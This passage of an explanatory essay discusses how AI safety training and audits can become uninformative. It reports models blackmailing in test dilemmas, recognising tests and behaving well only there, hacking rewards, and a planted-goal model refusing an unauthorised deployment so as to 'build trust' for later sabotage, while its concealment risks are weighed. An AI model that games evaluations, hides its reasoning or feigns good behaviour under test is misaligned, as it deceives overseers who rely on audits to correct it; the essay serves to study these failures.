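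Low scores on these tests did not always mean the model behaved better in general. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of behaviour. Training directly on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, and the model trained on advice had the best overall result. They call direct training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. A similar pattern appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

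The quality of the advice mattered more than its format. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. In separate experiments, training models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

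These experiments did not use a detector's score as a reward, so the models did not learn to evade a detector. The results still show how a measurement can become uninformative. If a developer trained an assistant on thousands of poems, each with a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable user, the poem test would show a large improvement even if the assistant remained just as sycophantic about business plans and medical questions. Teaching the assistant to explain why a writer benefits from honest criticism might reduce sycophancy in more settings, though Kutasov and colleagues didn't test sycophancy. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in settings that encourage it, so a reward that favours agreement might similarly overcome this kind of teaching.

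Researchers at Anthropic have given different accounts of how well safety training generalises. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) are more optimistic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy. The best methods beat those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on a benchmark not used in the search, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

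Both accounts can be right. Claude had to improve scores on several benchmarks for each failure at once, which probably ruled out many methods that would have raised only one score. A company that trains against a single sycophancy score lacks this safeguard. The second study also covered only failures that public benchmarks already measure, which may not include some forms of sycophancy, such as flattery that appears only with certain users.

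### Models that recognise a test

A separate audit is a fair check only if the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared 0% misaligned in Anthropic's tests because it had realised they were tests.

Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the two released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling its own tests. That training may have made the model better behaved in such situations, but it could also have taught the model to recognise staged dilemmas. A low score would fit either explanation. Similarly, if the prompts used to train a model against a sycophancy detector look different from real conversations, the model could learn to be candid only when a prompt looks like training.

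Anthropic has published a transcript from an audit of a model that researchers had given the hidden goal of sabotaging the company. In the audit, someone asked it to deploy a model without proper authorisation. It reasoned that going ahead could cause a security incident, and that if the request was a test, refusing "might build trust" and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It checked the documentation, found that the policy it had been shown did not exist, and refused. A well-behaved model would have done the same, so only the written reasoning revealed its motive.

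Written reasoning may soon stop revealing behaviour that survives safety training. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and worries that developers will learn less from outputs and written reasoning as models improve. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that read activations.

Another approach is to make audits more realistic. Anthropic added measures against test awareness to Petri in January 2026, and in a later experiment gave the auditing agent system prompts, tools and code from real deployments. The audits' average realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. Test awareness may therefore have had little effect on that behaviour, although at 32.8% the audits were probably still easy to recognise as tests.

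Realistic tests should be easier to write for sycophancy than for sabotage. A request for comments on a poem is an ordinary message, so a tester can check whether the model's praise changes to match the user's taste without inventing a company, an affair and a shutdown. But the three versions of the poem test have to go into separate conversations, because a model given all three together could easily infer their purpose.

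### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

All the auditing studies above test behaviours that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow fine-tuning changes only a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, so their targets may be easier to audit than models whose faults arise more diffusely. *AuditBench* gives some support to this concern, since the success rate fell by more than half when the researchers changed only how they planted and hid the same 14 behaviours. Ordinary sycophancy comes from human preferences across many different conversations, and it might leave no single trace for an auditor to find.

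Planted behaviours are in other ways harder to find than ordinary sycophancy. The researchers deliberately trained these models not to confess, whereas few developers would train an assistant to deny that it flatters people. Ordinary sycophancy also appears in everyday answers, which is why the agent found constant flattery so easily. An auditor looking for it needs to make many comparisons of the answers given to users with different opinions, but seldom needs a confession.

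Planted behaviours may also differ from sycophancy in how well they survive training. A sleeper agent's backdoor stays inactive during safety training unless someone happens to use the trigger, so the training has few chances to correct it. Sycophancy is active all the time, which suggests that it is easier to remove than a backdoor. But safety training did not reward the sleeper agents for using their backdoors, whereas an assistant that trains on user ratings keeps earning reward for flattery even as a detector penalises it. This suggests that penalising sycophancy is more likely to lead to concealment than penalising a backdoor.

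A closer test would start with an assistant that became sycophantic through ordinary preference training. Researchers could train one copy against a sycophancy detector, leave another unchanged, and give both to auditors who don't know which is which. The auditors would need tests that had not been used to design the detector or train the copy. Researchers could then compare the auditors' success on each copy with how often that copy's comments still followed the user's opinion.
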